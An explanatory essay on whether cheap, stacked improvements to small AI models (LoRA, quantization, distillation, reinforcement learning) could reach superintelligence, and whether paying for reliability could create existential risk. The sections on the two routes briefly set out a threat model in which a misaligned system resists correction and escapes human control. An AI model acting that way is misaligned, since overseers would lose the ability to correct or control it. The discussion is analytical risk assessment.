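# Could cheap, incremental AI improvements lead to superintelligence, and could consumer AI lead to existential risk?

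## The question and its two routes

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about it usually picture a few rich companies racing to build machines that outdo humans at everything, with one succeeding before anyone knows how to control the result. Cheap consumer products get less attention. Most people use AI through such products, including chatbots and phone assistants, and companies improve them a little at a time. Could these small improvements add up to AI far beyond human ability, and could customers who only want fewer mistakes end up funding something dangerous?

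Alex Hern, a technology journalist, raised both possibilities in the Guardian's TechScape newsletter of 9 May 2023. He had just interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a prize-winning computer scientist. Five days earlier, Hamilton (2023) had reported Hinton's fears about machines smarter than people in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. The same week, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published a leaked memo by a Google researcher who expected small, free models to overtake large companies' models.

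### Hern's argument

Hern himself expected a fairly calm outcome, in which a model that is right 99% of the time becomes cheap and reaches phones, while rich buyers pay for something better. To show how steeply the price of improvement might rise, he made up some figures: $1 billion to get from 99% to 99.9%, another $10 billion to reach 99.99%, and a further $100 billion to reach 99.999%. Each step, which engineers call a "nine", cuts the error rate tenfold.

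| Share of answers right | Wrong answers per million | Extra spending in Hern's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | (starting point) |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 99.99% | 100 | $10 billion |
| 99.999% | 10 | $100 billion |

The dollar figures illustrate a pattern and are not estimates of what any real model costs. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and removes a tenth as many errors, so the cost of each error avoided rises a hundredfold. The first step costs $1 billion and prevents 9,000 wrong answers per million, while the last costs $100 billion and prevents 90 per million.

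Someone who asks a phone twenty questions a day gets a wrong answer about every five days if it is 99% accurate, every fifty days at 99.9%, every sixteen months or so at 99.99%, and every fourteen years or nearly so at 99.999%. An error every five days is annoying, so a customer might pay something for the first improvement, but an ordinary customer probably wouldn't notice the last one.

Hern contrasted this with self-driving cars. A company can't put a car on the road if it does the right thing only 99% of the time, because the remaining 1% includes crashes. The company has to keep spending to reach 99.9%, then 99.99%, until the car is safe enough, or give up. But a company can sell a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, and can stop there if customers are happy.

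His other comparison was with supersonic flight. Engineers built airliners that flew faster than sound, but most passengers kept buying cheaper seats on slower aircraft. Being able to build a faster airliner didn't guarantee a mass market for it. If AI follows the same pattern, most of the world will have good-enough models on its phones and otherwise look much as it did before. This comparison needs checking against how people actually buy AI.

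Hern allowed two ways this could still end in disaster. On the accumulation route, small improvements to light, cheap models might add up to superintelligence. On the reliability route, customers might want the last fractions of a percent of reliability so badly, and pay so much for them, that existential risk follows. Hern suggested each route in a single sentence of a newsletter, and each depends on several separate claims, any of which could be false.

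### What the words mean

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer. It is trained rather than written rule by rule. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers run huge numbers of examples through a network of simple processing units and adjust the strengths of the connections whenever the network gets something wrong. Those strengths, called weights, and some other numbers learned in the same way are the model's parameters. After training, the parameters determine how the model turns a question into an answer.

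The number of parameters largely determines where a model can run, since a device has to hold them in memory. Ten billion parameters at half a byte each take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a good phone. A model with five hundred billion parameters at two bytes each needs 1,000 gigabytes, and so has to run on machines in a data centre. A small model is one that can run on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card.

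Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a small model trained on a very large amount of text can use as much compute as a bigger model trained on less. A model's small size is therefore a guide to what it costs to run, but may be a rather poor guide to what it cost to make. Developers also often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and the price of the small model doesn't include the cost of the large one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

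A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and usually one of those trained with the most compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone, without a fixed threshold for parameters or compute, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. A small model said to have "caught up with the frontier" may therefore have matched the frontier of two years ago and still be far behind the current one.

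Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own equipment and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. An assistant on a phone may therefore be a large model running in a data centre. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system, which is the finished product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. Hern's cheap model that reaches everybody's phone could run on the phone itself or on its developer's computers, but the accumulation route is about models that are small in the strict sense.

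Superintelligence is the most demanding of these terms. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1990s paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from scientific invention to wisdom and dealing with others. The definition doesn't require a single enormous model, so a group of AI systems that together far exceeded the best humans at nearly all intellectual work would also qualify. But it does require breadth. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic and almost never errs, yet this brings it no closer to superintelligence. The same could be true of a phone assistant that answered everyday questions with 99.999% accuracy, because accuracy depends on which questions people ask.

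Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the definition of existential risk that later writers start from, a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted a world war with conventional weapons as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. By the same standard, an AI failure that shut down hospitals across a continent would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

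That wording is awkward because a machine civilisation that replaced humans would itself be intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* refers to potential for "desirable future development", which makes it clearer that the survival of some form of intelligence isn't enough. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining the term through human extinction alone and finds that this leaves out some cases that analysts care about. People could survive but permanently lose any say over their own future. This report also counts that loss as existential, and it matters particularly for the reliability route.

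### The accumulation route

Spelled out, the route from small improvements to disaster has five premises.

1. Cheap improvements to AI models keep coming.
2. The improvements add up, so that one model can have the benefit of most of them at once.
3. They add up for small models even without large models to lean on.
4. They do not run out at some level below superintelligence.
5. The superintelligence that results escapes human control.

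The first four together would establish that small improvements can lead to superintelligence. Getting from there to existential risk takes the fifth.

"Improvement" here includes more than better training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computation when they are used. Developers also build software around a model so that it can use tools. Any of these improvements can be cheap, and whether they will continue is an empirical question.

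Whether incremental improvements add up is a separate empirical question. Two improvements that each remove a tenth of a model's errors might together remove nearly a fifth. They might also remove the same errors, or the second might undo some of the first's gains. A long list of successful small projects doesn't settle this, since each may have started from the same original model without including the others' improvements.

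Much of the argument depends on the third premise, which is easy to miss. Suppose small models get better every year, but only because developers distil them from ever larger ones. The improvement on phones would be real, but it would depend on the expensive race to build larger models, and would soon stop if those models stopped improving. Hern's suggestion is interesting because it seems to offer a path to superintelligence without giant training runs, but that path exists only if small models can improve independently of large ones. One can settle this, at least in principle, by tracing where the small models' gains come from.

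Premise 4 makes a different claim from premise 1, although the two look alike. If the first improvement is worth 1 point on some scale of ability, the next half a point, the next a quarter, and so on, the improvements can continue forever without their total exceeding 2 points. If they shrink more slowly, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total eventually passes any level, although each further point takes longer to gain. Both patterns are compatible with there always being another improvement. Which pattern fits small models is an empirical question. There is also a conceptual question of whether a model still counts as small if it becomes superintelligent only as one of a million linked copies, or by thinking for a month in a data centre.

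On the last premise, the definition of superintelligence does not imply that a system would escape human control. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That would require more than superintelligence, most obviously misalignment (the system consistently pursues something its developers or users did not want) together with the ability to resist correction. Estimates of how likely this is rest partly on evidence about how AI systems behave and partly on arguments about what a system with given goals would have reason to do. To be existential, the loss of control would also have to be permanent and drastic.

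### The reliability route

The second route has four premises, and superintelligence doesn't appear in any of them.

1. Buyers pay for extra nines after a cheap model that is 99% right is available.
2. The money really does buy them.
3. Systems that make fewer errors come to act for long stretches without a human checking each step.
4. Such action can be dangerous on an existential scale.

The first premise is about demand, and it could hold even without demand from the average phone owner. A bank, an army or a software company might value 99.99% accuracy highly, and a few such buyers could finance a lot of development. The second premise is about engineering. More spending may fix some errors but not others, for example because the question is ambiguous or nobody has the information needed to answer it. Both premises are empirical, and each could be true for one kind of work and false for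 another.

Fewer errors should allow AI agents, which plan, use tools and pursue a goal with little supervision, to work more autonomously. A long task has many steps, and a single uncorrected mistake can spoil the whole, so the error rate limits how long a task people can sensibly hand over. This premise rests partly on mathematics and partly on observation. The mathematics depends on an assumption about how errors occur and whether the agent can repair them, and real agents may not fit that assumption. Even a system that could work alone for a week will do so only if someone decides to let it.

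Most of the conceptual difficulty is in the fourth premise, because it isn't obvious how a reliable system could be a threat. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions for which a system was designed. But a very reliable agent might carry out the wishes of someone who intends great harm. Or it might score 99.999% on the work its maker measured and behave quite differently in conditions that nobody tested. Even without rebellion or malice, people could come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control over important parts of society wears away, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Better reliability would plausibly speed this up, since people hand over more to a system that rarely fails. Deciding whether any of these outcomes could be bad and irreversible enough to meet Bostrom's standard takes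 argument as well as data.

### How the routes relate

The two routes start from nearly opposite market outcomes. The accumulation route can begin in the world Hern expected, where almost everyone is content with a cheap model and many developers keep tinkering with it. The reliability route requires enough buyers to be dissatisfied with such a model. Evidence that customers settle for good enough therefore counts against the reliability route but not the accumulation route. Both markets could also exist side by side, as economy seats and private jets do.

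Either route may therefore fail while the other holds. If small models turn out to depend completely on large ones, the accumulation route fails at its third premise, but a hospital or an army may still pay for an agent that can run unsupervised for months. If the last nines of reliability turn out to be unaffordable, the reliability route fails at its second premise, but cheap models may keep improving at everything else.

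Each route depends on all of its premises, so it is less likely to hold than its individual steps suggest. Someone who gave each of the five accumulation premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would have to give the whole route about 33%. With four premises, the figure would be about 41%. The 80% is only illustrative. If both routes failed, the deliberate race to build superintelligence would be unaffected, since neither route describes it.

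## How cheap improvements to a small model are made and stacked

The leaked Google memo argued at length that small improvements add up. *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer who had posted it on an internal Google system in early April. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad, who published it on 4 May for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, noted above the text that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

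### Sernau's argument

Sernau was reacting to a few weeks of rapid development. On 24 February 2023, Meta launched LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but someone leaked them about a week later. By mid-March, people were fine-tuning LLaMA within hours on a single gaming graphics card. Several groups then released chatbots that they said cost $100 to $300 to train, not counting what Meta had spent on making LLaMA.

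Sernau argued that a fine-tuning update for a popular small model costs about $100 and takes less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea can make one and share it for others to build on. One group teaches the model to follow instructions, and later groups add dialogue, reasoning or tool use. The small model keeps all these improvements, whereas a company that trains a giant model from scratch discards its earlier ones each time. He concluded that the cumulative effect of these updates soon overcomes the disadvantage of starting with a smaller model.

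He was making a point about business, not superintelligence. But if he was right, the second premise of the accumulation route (improvements add up in one model) holds for small models, and giant training runs look much less important.

His main evidence that the gap was closing was a chart described in Willison (2023), *Leaked Google document*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had graded several chatbots' answers on a scale where ChatGPT scored 100%. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters got 68%. Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA released two weeks later, got 76%, and Vicuna, a week after that, got 92%, just behind Google's own chatbot, Bard, at 93%. Sernau himself called this way of grading suspect. The chart also shows two separate attempts to improve the same model, rather than improvements stacked on each other, because Vicuna's makers fine-tuned the original LLaMA and not Alpaca.

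### How LoRA works

The $100 update depends on a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each matrix takes in a list of numbers that represents a piece of text and turns it into another list. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the grid. LoRA leaves the grid alone and trains a small correction beside it:

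1. Freeze the original matrix, W.
2. Create two thin matrices, A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B 4,096 rows and 8 columns. The 8 is the rank of the update.
3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
4. Train the model on the new examples, changing only A and B. For an input x, the model now computes Wx + BAx, usually with a fixed scaling factor on the second part.
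5. When training ends, either add BA to W permanently or keep A and B as a separate small file.

Rank measures how many independent changes a matrix can make. In a rank-1 update, A reduces the input to a single number, and B scales one fixed pattern of changes to the output by that number. The update can therefore respond to one feature of the text, in one way. A rank-8 update can do this for eight features at once.

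A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries. The two thin matrices have 65,536 together, which is 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues tried LoRA on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred specialised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the original model, instead of 35,000.

The saving in computation is much smaller. Every training example still has to pass through the frozen matrix, forwards and backwards, before the computer can work out how to adjust A and B. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, reports that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning. So an update costs $100 mainly because the set of examples is small and somebody else has paid for the base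 model.

Updates can in principle be stacked. After one person has added BA to W, the next can freeze the result and train a new pair of thin matrices on top. The rank of the total change can be as high as the sum of the updates' ranks. With a rank of 8 each, 512 updates could reach 4,096, which is full rank for this matrix. At $100 each, they would cost about $51,000. Sernau's claim that the sum of low-rank updates "need not be" low rank is therefore correct, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about building a large change in stages.

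### Why full rank does not mean greater ability

Rank measures how many directions a change covers, not whether the change improves the model. A matrix of random numbers almost certainly has full rank, but adding one with large enough values to W would make the model output gibberish.

A higher rank doesn't always help. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, a rank-1 update gave 73.4% accuracy and a rank-64 update gave 73.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. They didn't expect a low rank to be enough for every task. For example, they thought retraining the whole model could well work better when adapting it to a language absent from its training.

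People have also tried building a model almost entirely out of stacked low-rank updates. *ReLoRA* (2023) describes a method that trains thin matrices, merges them into the model, and repeats with new ones. Its developers used it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but trained each one in the ordinary way for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps. Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating ReLoRA*, skipped that initial training. They trained models of about 11 million and 66 million parameters on 41.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), merging every 2,000 steps, and compared each with an ordinary model of similar size. The stacked model nearly matched the ordinary one at the smaller size. At the larger size it was clearly worse, especially on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Weiss and colleagues ran each model only once, and a phone today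 can hold a model a hundred times bigger, so this is weak evidence about LLaMA. But it goes against the idea that a sum of low-rank updates is as good as full training so long as the ranks add up.

Stacking updates can also weaken skills the model learned from earlier ones. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested this by training RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on six tasks in a row, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another and checking factual claims. After each task they merged the LoRA update into the model and began a new one, much as Sernau imagined the open-source community doing. The LoRA models did as well as the fully fine-tuned ones on the first task, but they lost earlier skills much faster as they were trained on more tasks, and those with the lowest ranks lost them fastest.

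This was surprising because a single LoRA update usually disturbs a model less than full fine-tuning does. Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the damage to "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in the updated matrices that don't resemble any in the original. One update added a few of these and six added many, while full fine-tuning added almost none.

Some of the damage is avoidable. For one model, a version of Llama 2 trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues removed a third of the forgetting by shrinking the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix, which lowered accuracy by 0.1%. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports saving roughly 4 percentage points of the original skill by penalising changes to the weights that the old tasks depend on. But the more strongly the penalty protects old skills, the less or the more slowly the model learns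 new ones.

In an open community, many people would often update the same base at the same time and someone would then merge their updates, rather than stacking them in sequence. Merged updates can interfere with each other. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) stored the contents of different documents in separate LoRA updates, then merged only those needed to answer a set of questions, from one to five at a time. The answers got worse with each update added. Training the separate updates more thoroughly may not help, since *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that training them for a long time made the merged model worse.

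Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a general rule by merging growing numbers of specialised versions of a model and measuring how well the result predicted text. Most of the gain came from the first few versions, and the error then levelled off at a floor, which was lower for larger base models. If the same holds for open-source updates in general, no number of them lets a small model overcome its "size disadvantage". The rule covers updates that people train separately and then merge. A long sequence in which each update builds on the last might escape it, although the model would then tend to forget what it learned from earlier updates.

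One way to avoid interference is to never merge updates permanently. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that keeps a collection of updates, picks the relevant ones for each input, and gives the others almost no weight. Shuttleworth and colleagues also recommend keeping updates separate. This is a sensible way to run a small model with many specialities, but it is less clear that it produces the compounding Sernau had in mind, in which better reasoning improves tool use and so on. A system that mostly switches skills on and off gets limited benefit from having them together.

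Another reason to doubt that cheap updates make up for a model's small size is that they may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. A model gets its broad knowledge from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training on an enormous amount of text. Hu and colleagues compared one of their GPT-3 updates with the matrix it modified and found that the update mainly strengthened directions that were present in the matrix but weak, by a factor of about twenty. They suggested that LoRA amplifies features that pretraining had "learned but not emphasized".

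*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that full fine-tuning makes changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update, and that LoRA at the usual low ranks learned substantially less. Thinking Machines later found no difference between the two on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that LoRA covered all of the model's layers, but LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded the capacity of its thin matrices. Together, these results suggest that a cheap update can hold a modest amount of new material but is too small for anything like a second pretraining. A stack of 512 updates would have enough capacity, since it would contain twice as many trained numbers as the matrix itself. But somebody would still have to find that much data and pay for the computation to learn from it, which would make the process rather like the full training run that stacking was supposed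 to replace.

### Quantization and curated data

Besides LoRA, another cheap method is quantization, which makes a finished model smaller by storing each parameter less precisely. A parameter usually takes up 16 bits. With 4 bits the computer can distinguish only 16 values, so it rounds each parameter to the nearest one. If the values are 0.1 apart, 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 4 bits, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 6.5 gigabytes instead of 26. According to Sernau's timeline, on 18 March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov used quantization to run LLaMA at a practical speed on a MacBook without a graphics card.

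Quantization lets people run a model that they otherwise couldn't. It doesn't add to the abilities the model gained in training, and rounding can slightly reduce them. The memory savings are also limited. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts memory by three quarters, and developers can then halve the number of bits only twice more before reaching one bit per parameter. However, they can use the saved memory to run a model with more parameters on the same device.

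Curating data means choosing fewer but better training examples. Sernau noticed that many open-source projects saved time this way, and thought data quality would matter more than quantity. A good set of examples lets a small model learn more from each hour of training. Unlike a LoRA update, it also works with any model. The Open Assistant project, for instance, used its dataset of human-rated conversations to train both LLaMA and Pythia-12B, an unrelated open model.

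Curated data does not always depend on a larger model. People can write and select examples themselves, as Open Assistant's volunteers did. But Sernau reported that the usual methods were filtering the best responses of an existing model, which is close to distillation, and taking data from other projects.

### Distillation and what imitation can transfer

Researchers call the large model in distillation the teacher and the small one the student. In the classic version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words. Suppose a text begins "The bird on the fence was a". Ordinary training uses only the word that came next, perhaps "sparrow". A teacher might give "sparrow" 40%, "robin" 30%, "crow" 15% and "piano" almost nothing. Training adjusts the student's parameters until its own percentages come close to these, so it learns from a single example that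 robins and crows are plausible and pianos are not. This extra information is one reason a small model can learn faster from a teacher than from raw text.

Companies that run closed models don't usually reveal these probabilities, but outsiders can still collect a model's written answers and fine-tune their own model on them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) calls this imitation and reports an early test of Sernau's optimism. The eight researchers had been optimistic themselves, and seven of them had built the chatbot Koala for $100. Sernau cited Koala because people comparing it with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

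For the new experiment, they gathered conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online, along with other public collections of its answers. They fine-tuned three models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of this material. They then had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

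Gudibande and colleagues then gave the models tests with right and wrong answers, covering factual knowledge, programming and exam questions. Broad imitation did not improve on plain LLaMA's scores and sometimes lowered them. They also tried narrower imitation, training the same models on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of one of the tests. ChatGPT itself answered 31% of the questions on that test correctly.

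| LLaMA model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened the gap to 16 points. The crowd workers had missed this because the imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The best-trained imitator did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT itself did on a second try. Nearly all of the imitator's answers sounded authoritative, whether or not they were true.

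Gudibande and colleagues attributed the result to the small amount of data. The conversations came to perhaps a thousandth of a model's pretraining data, which is enough to teach it how to present an answer but not the facts. Moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations. They allowed that a huge and varied set of imitation data might work, as might using the teacher to score the student's own attempts. The experiment therefore shows that cheap, broad imitation mostly copies the teacher's manner, not that distillation fails in general. It also shows how easily the comparisons behind Sernau's "closing gap" could mislead, since they too relied on people or GPT-4 to judge whole answers.

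Of the cheap methods, distillation relies most on earlier spending. The student model gets knowledge or skill that somebody paid to put into the teacher model, and Gudibande and colleagues regard the teacher's ability as a rough limit on what an imitator can reach.

### Reinforcement learning on small models

Reinforcement learning doesn't require worked solutions from people or a larger model. The small model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics or programming.

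Thinking Machines tested how small a LoRA update can be and still match full fine-tuning. One experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the lowest rank possible. A larger experiment trained Qwen3, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, on harder problems, then tested it on new questions from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Models trained with LoRA at different ranks improved at almost the same rate as those trained with full fine-tuning. With both methods, the models learned to check their own work and to go back when an approach failed.

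This is because this kind of training provides very little information. Each attempt is graded right or wrong, which gives about one bit. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short text document. A rank-1 update for this model has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that much information.

This is the strongest support for Sernau in the later research. In this setting, a cheap update works as well as an expensive one and can teach a small model to reason at greater length. But the small amount of information in the update also suggests that the method relies heavily on pretraining. Forty kilobytes probably can't contain much mathematics. More likely, the model already knew most of the steps and learned which habits led to right answers. Such learning can still be valuable, since a person who knows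 all the rules of algebra may fail an exam by not checking their work.

A firmer limit is that the base model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. If it never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. Thinking Machines ran the first experiment on Llama partly because Qwen's developers had included data in pretraining that improved its mathematics, which made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added.

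### How the prediction turned out

Sernau was right that fine-tuning would become cheap and that LoRA was worth taking seriously. But he seems to have been wrong in his stronger prediction that small models would advance by accumulating updates while retraining from scratch became a costly mistake.

The models researchers chose to work with suggest that two years of stacked updates did not make the leaked LLaMA better than its successors. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the original LLaMA in 2023, Shuttleworth and colleagues used Llama 2 in 2024, and Thinking Machines used Llama 3 and Qwen3 in 2025. Each later group chose a newer family, which its developers had pretrained from scratch. If stacked updates had made the leaked LLaMA better than these models, at least some of the later researchers would probably have started from it. This evidence is indirect, since researchers have other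 reasons to prefer a clean and well-documented model.

Stacked LoRA updates also can't be carried over to a new base model, because each one corrects particular numbers in a particular matrix and is useless once those numbers change. Willison noted in 2023 that training a model from scratch invalidates the LoRA work that people did on the old one. Sernau took this as a reason not to retrain. Developers retrained anyway and people moved to the new models, presumably because a better base was worth more than the updates they lost. Even Sernau's own timeline includes an example from March 2023, when the chip company Cerebras trained a set of open models from scratch. He welcomed it because the community would no longer depend on LLaMA.

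What accumulated was mostly outside the weights, in datasets, software and training methods. These carry over from one base model to the next, as Open Assistant's conversations did, and make each new model cheaper to improve. This is cumulative progress, and it fits much of what Sernau saw in the spring of 2023. But someone still has to pay for a new pretraining run whenever the base model needs to get better, although that run may cost far less for a small model than for a frontier model. The accumulation route can still work with repeated small training runs instead of $100 patches, as long as the new small models don't themselves owe their gains to larger teachers.

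## Whether small models advance without large ones

Small models have improved a great deal without getting bigger. In October 2023, Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, scored 18% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions where guessing scores about 25%. In May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 61%. GPT-4 had scored 31% in June 2023, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

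People often confuse this with two other claims, that small models are closing the gap to the frontier and that they would have improved without frontier models to learn from. The accumulation route depends on the second claim. DeepSeek's model doesn't support that claim, because DeepSeek made it by distilling its large reasoning model, R1, into a small Qwen3 model, as the full name (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B) indicates.

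### Taking a modern model apart

Distillation needs a larger model, but anyone can use a better training method once its inventors publish it. If such methods help small training runs as much as big ones, small models can improve without large ones. The usual starting point is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on hundreds of language models, that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers in 2023 could match a 2012 training run's performance with 1/22,000 of the compute.

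Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain piece by piece in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old method needs 1,000 units of compute and the new one needs 250, the gain is 4. They judged performance by loss, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token of a text.

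They began with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Nearly all of today's language models use this network design, which dates from 2017. They swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
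| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubles efficiency by itself, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. For the changes made to Transformers since 2017, that product is 3.55-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 1.33-fold when they reversed all the changes at once. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The product there was 21.7-fold, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

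They suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested the engine this way would overestimate how much better engines contributed to the car's progress, and would make the same mistake with every other part. This bears on the accumulation route's second premise, because a list of successful improvements can exaggerate their combined effect. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs, their figure for the changes since 2017 rose from 1.33 to 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

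Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so they took estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might double efficiency. Better data might triple it, and better ways of splitting text into tokens might improve it by a factor of 1.6. With these included, the total gain is a factor of about 76, still 290 times smaller than the 22,000 they were trying to explain.

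### Why a gain can grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Their fitted curves have the form L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α), where L is loss, C is training compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 represents the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute increases, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

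Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the small difference between their exponents adds up. To get the removable part down to 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To get it down to 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. If the curves continue, the factor was about 77 at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the newer components, which are smaller changes, seem to help about equally at any scale.

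A better way to divide compute between a model's parameters and its training data also produced a gain that grew with scale. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer with 100 times more compute would train a model with about 29 times as many parameters on only 3.5 times as much data. The Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, increases both about equally, so each would grow roughly tenfold. The difference hardly matters for small training runs, but in large ones the older rule leaves the model with far too little data.

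Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360, or about 11.7 doublings. Because gains multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to divide the credit. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes that depend on scale, account for 10.4 of the doublings, or 88%. Ho and colleagues' figure is still 6.5 times as large as this total.

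The same advances have helped much less with training at a very small scale. At 10^16 operations, close to the size of the experiments, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20-fold. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give 32-fold over ten years. So a hobbyist may have gained less from a decade of new methods than from buying a new graphics card. People with small budgets could also overlook the best ideas, because a method that works well at scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

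These large numbers depend heavily on extrapolation. The scaling experiments used models with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, while a phone can run one with billions. The 2023 estimate also assumes tens of thousands of times more compute than the biggest test run. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the results at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. Changes that depend on scale would still account for most of the gain. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

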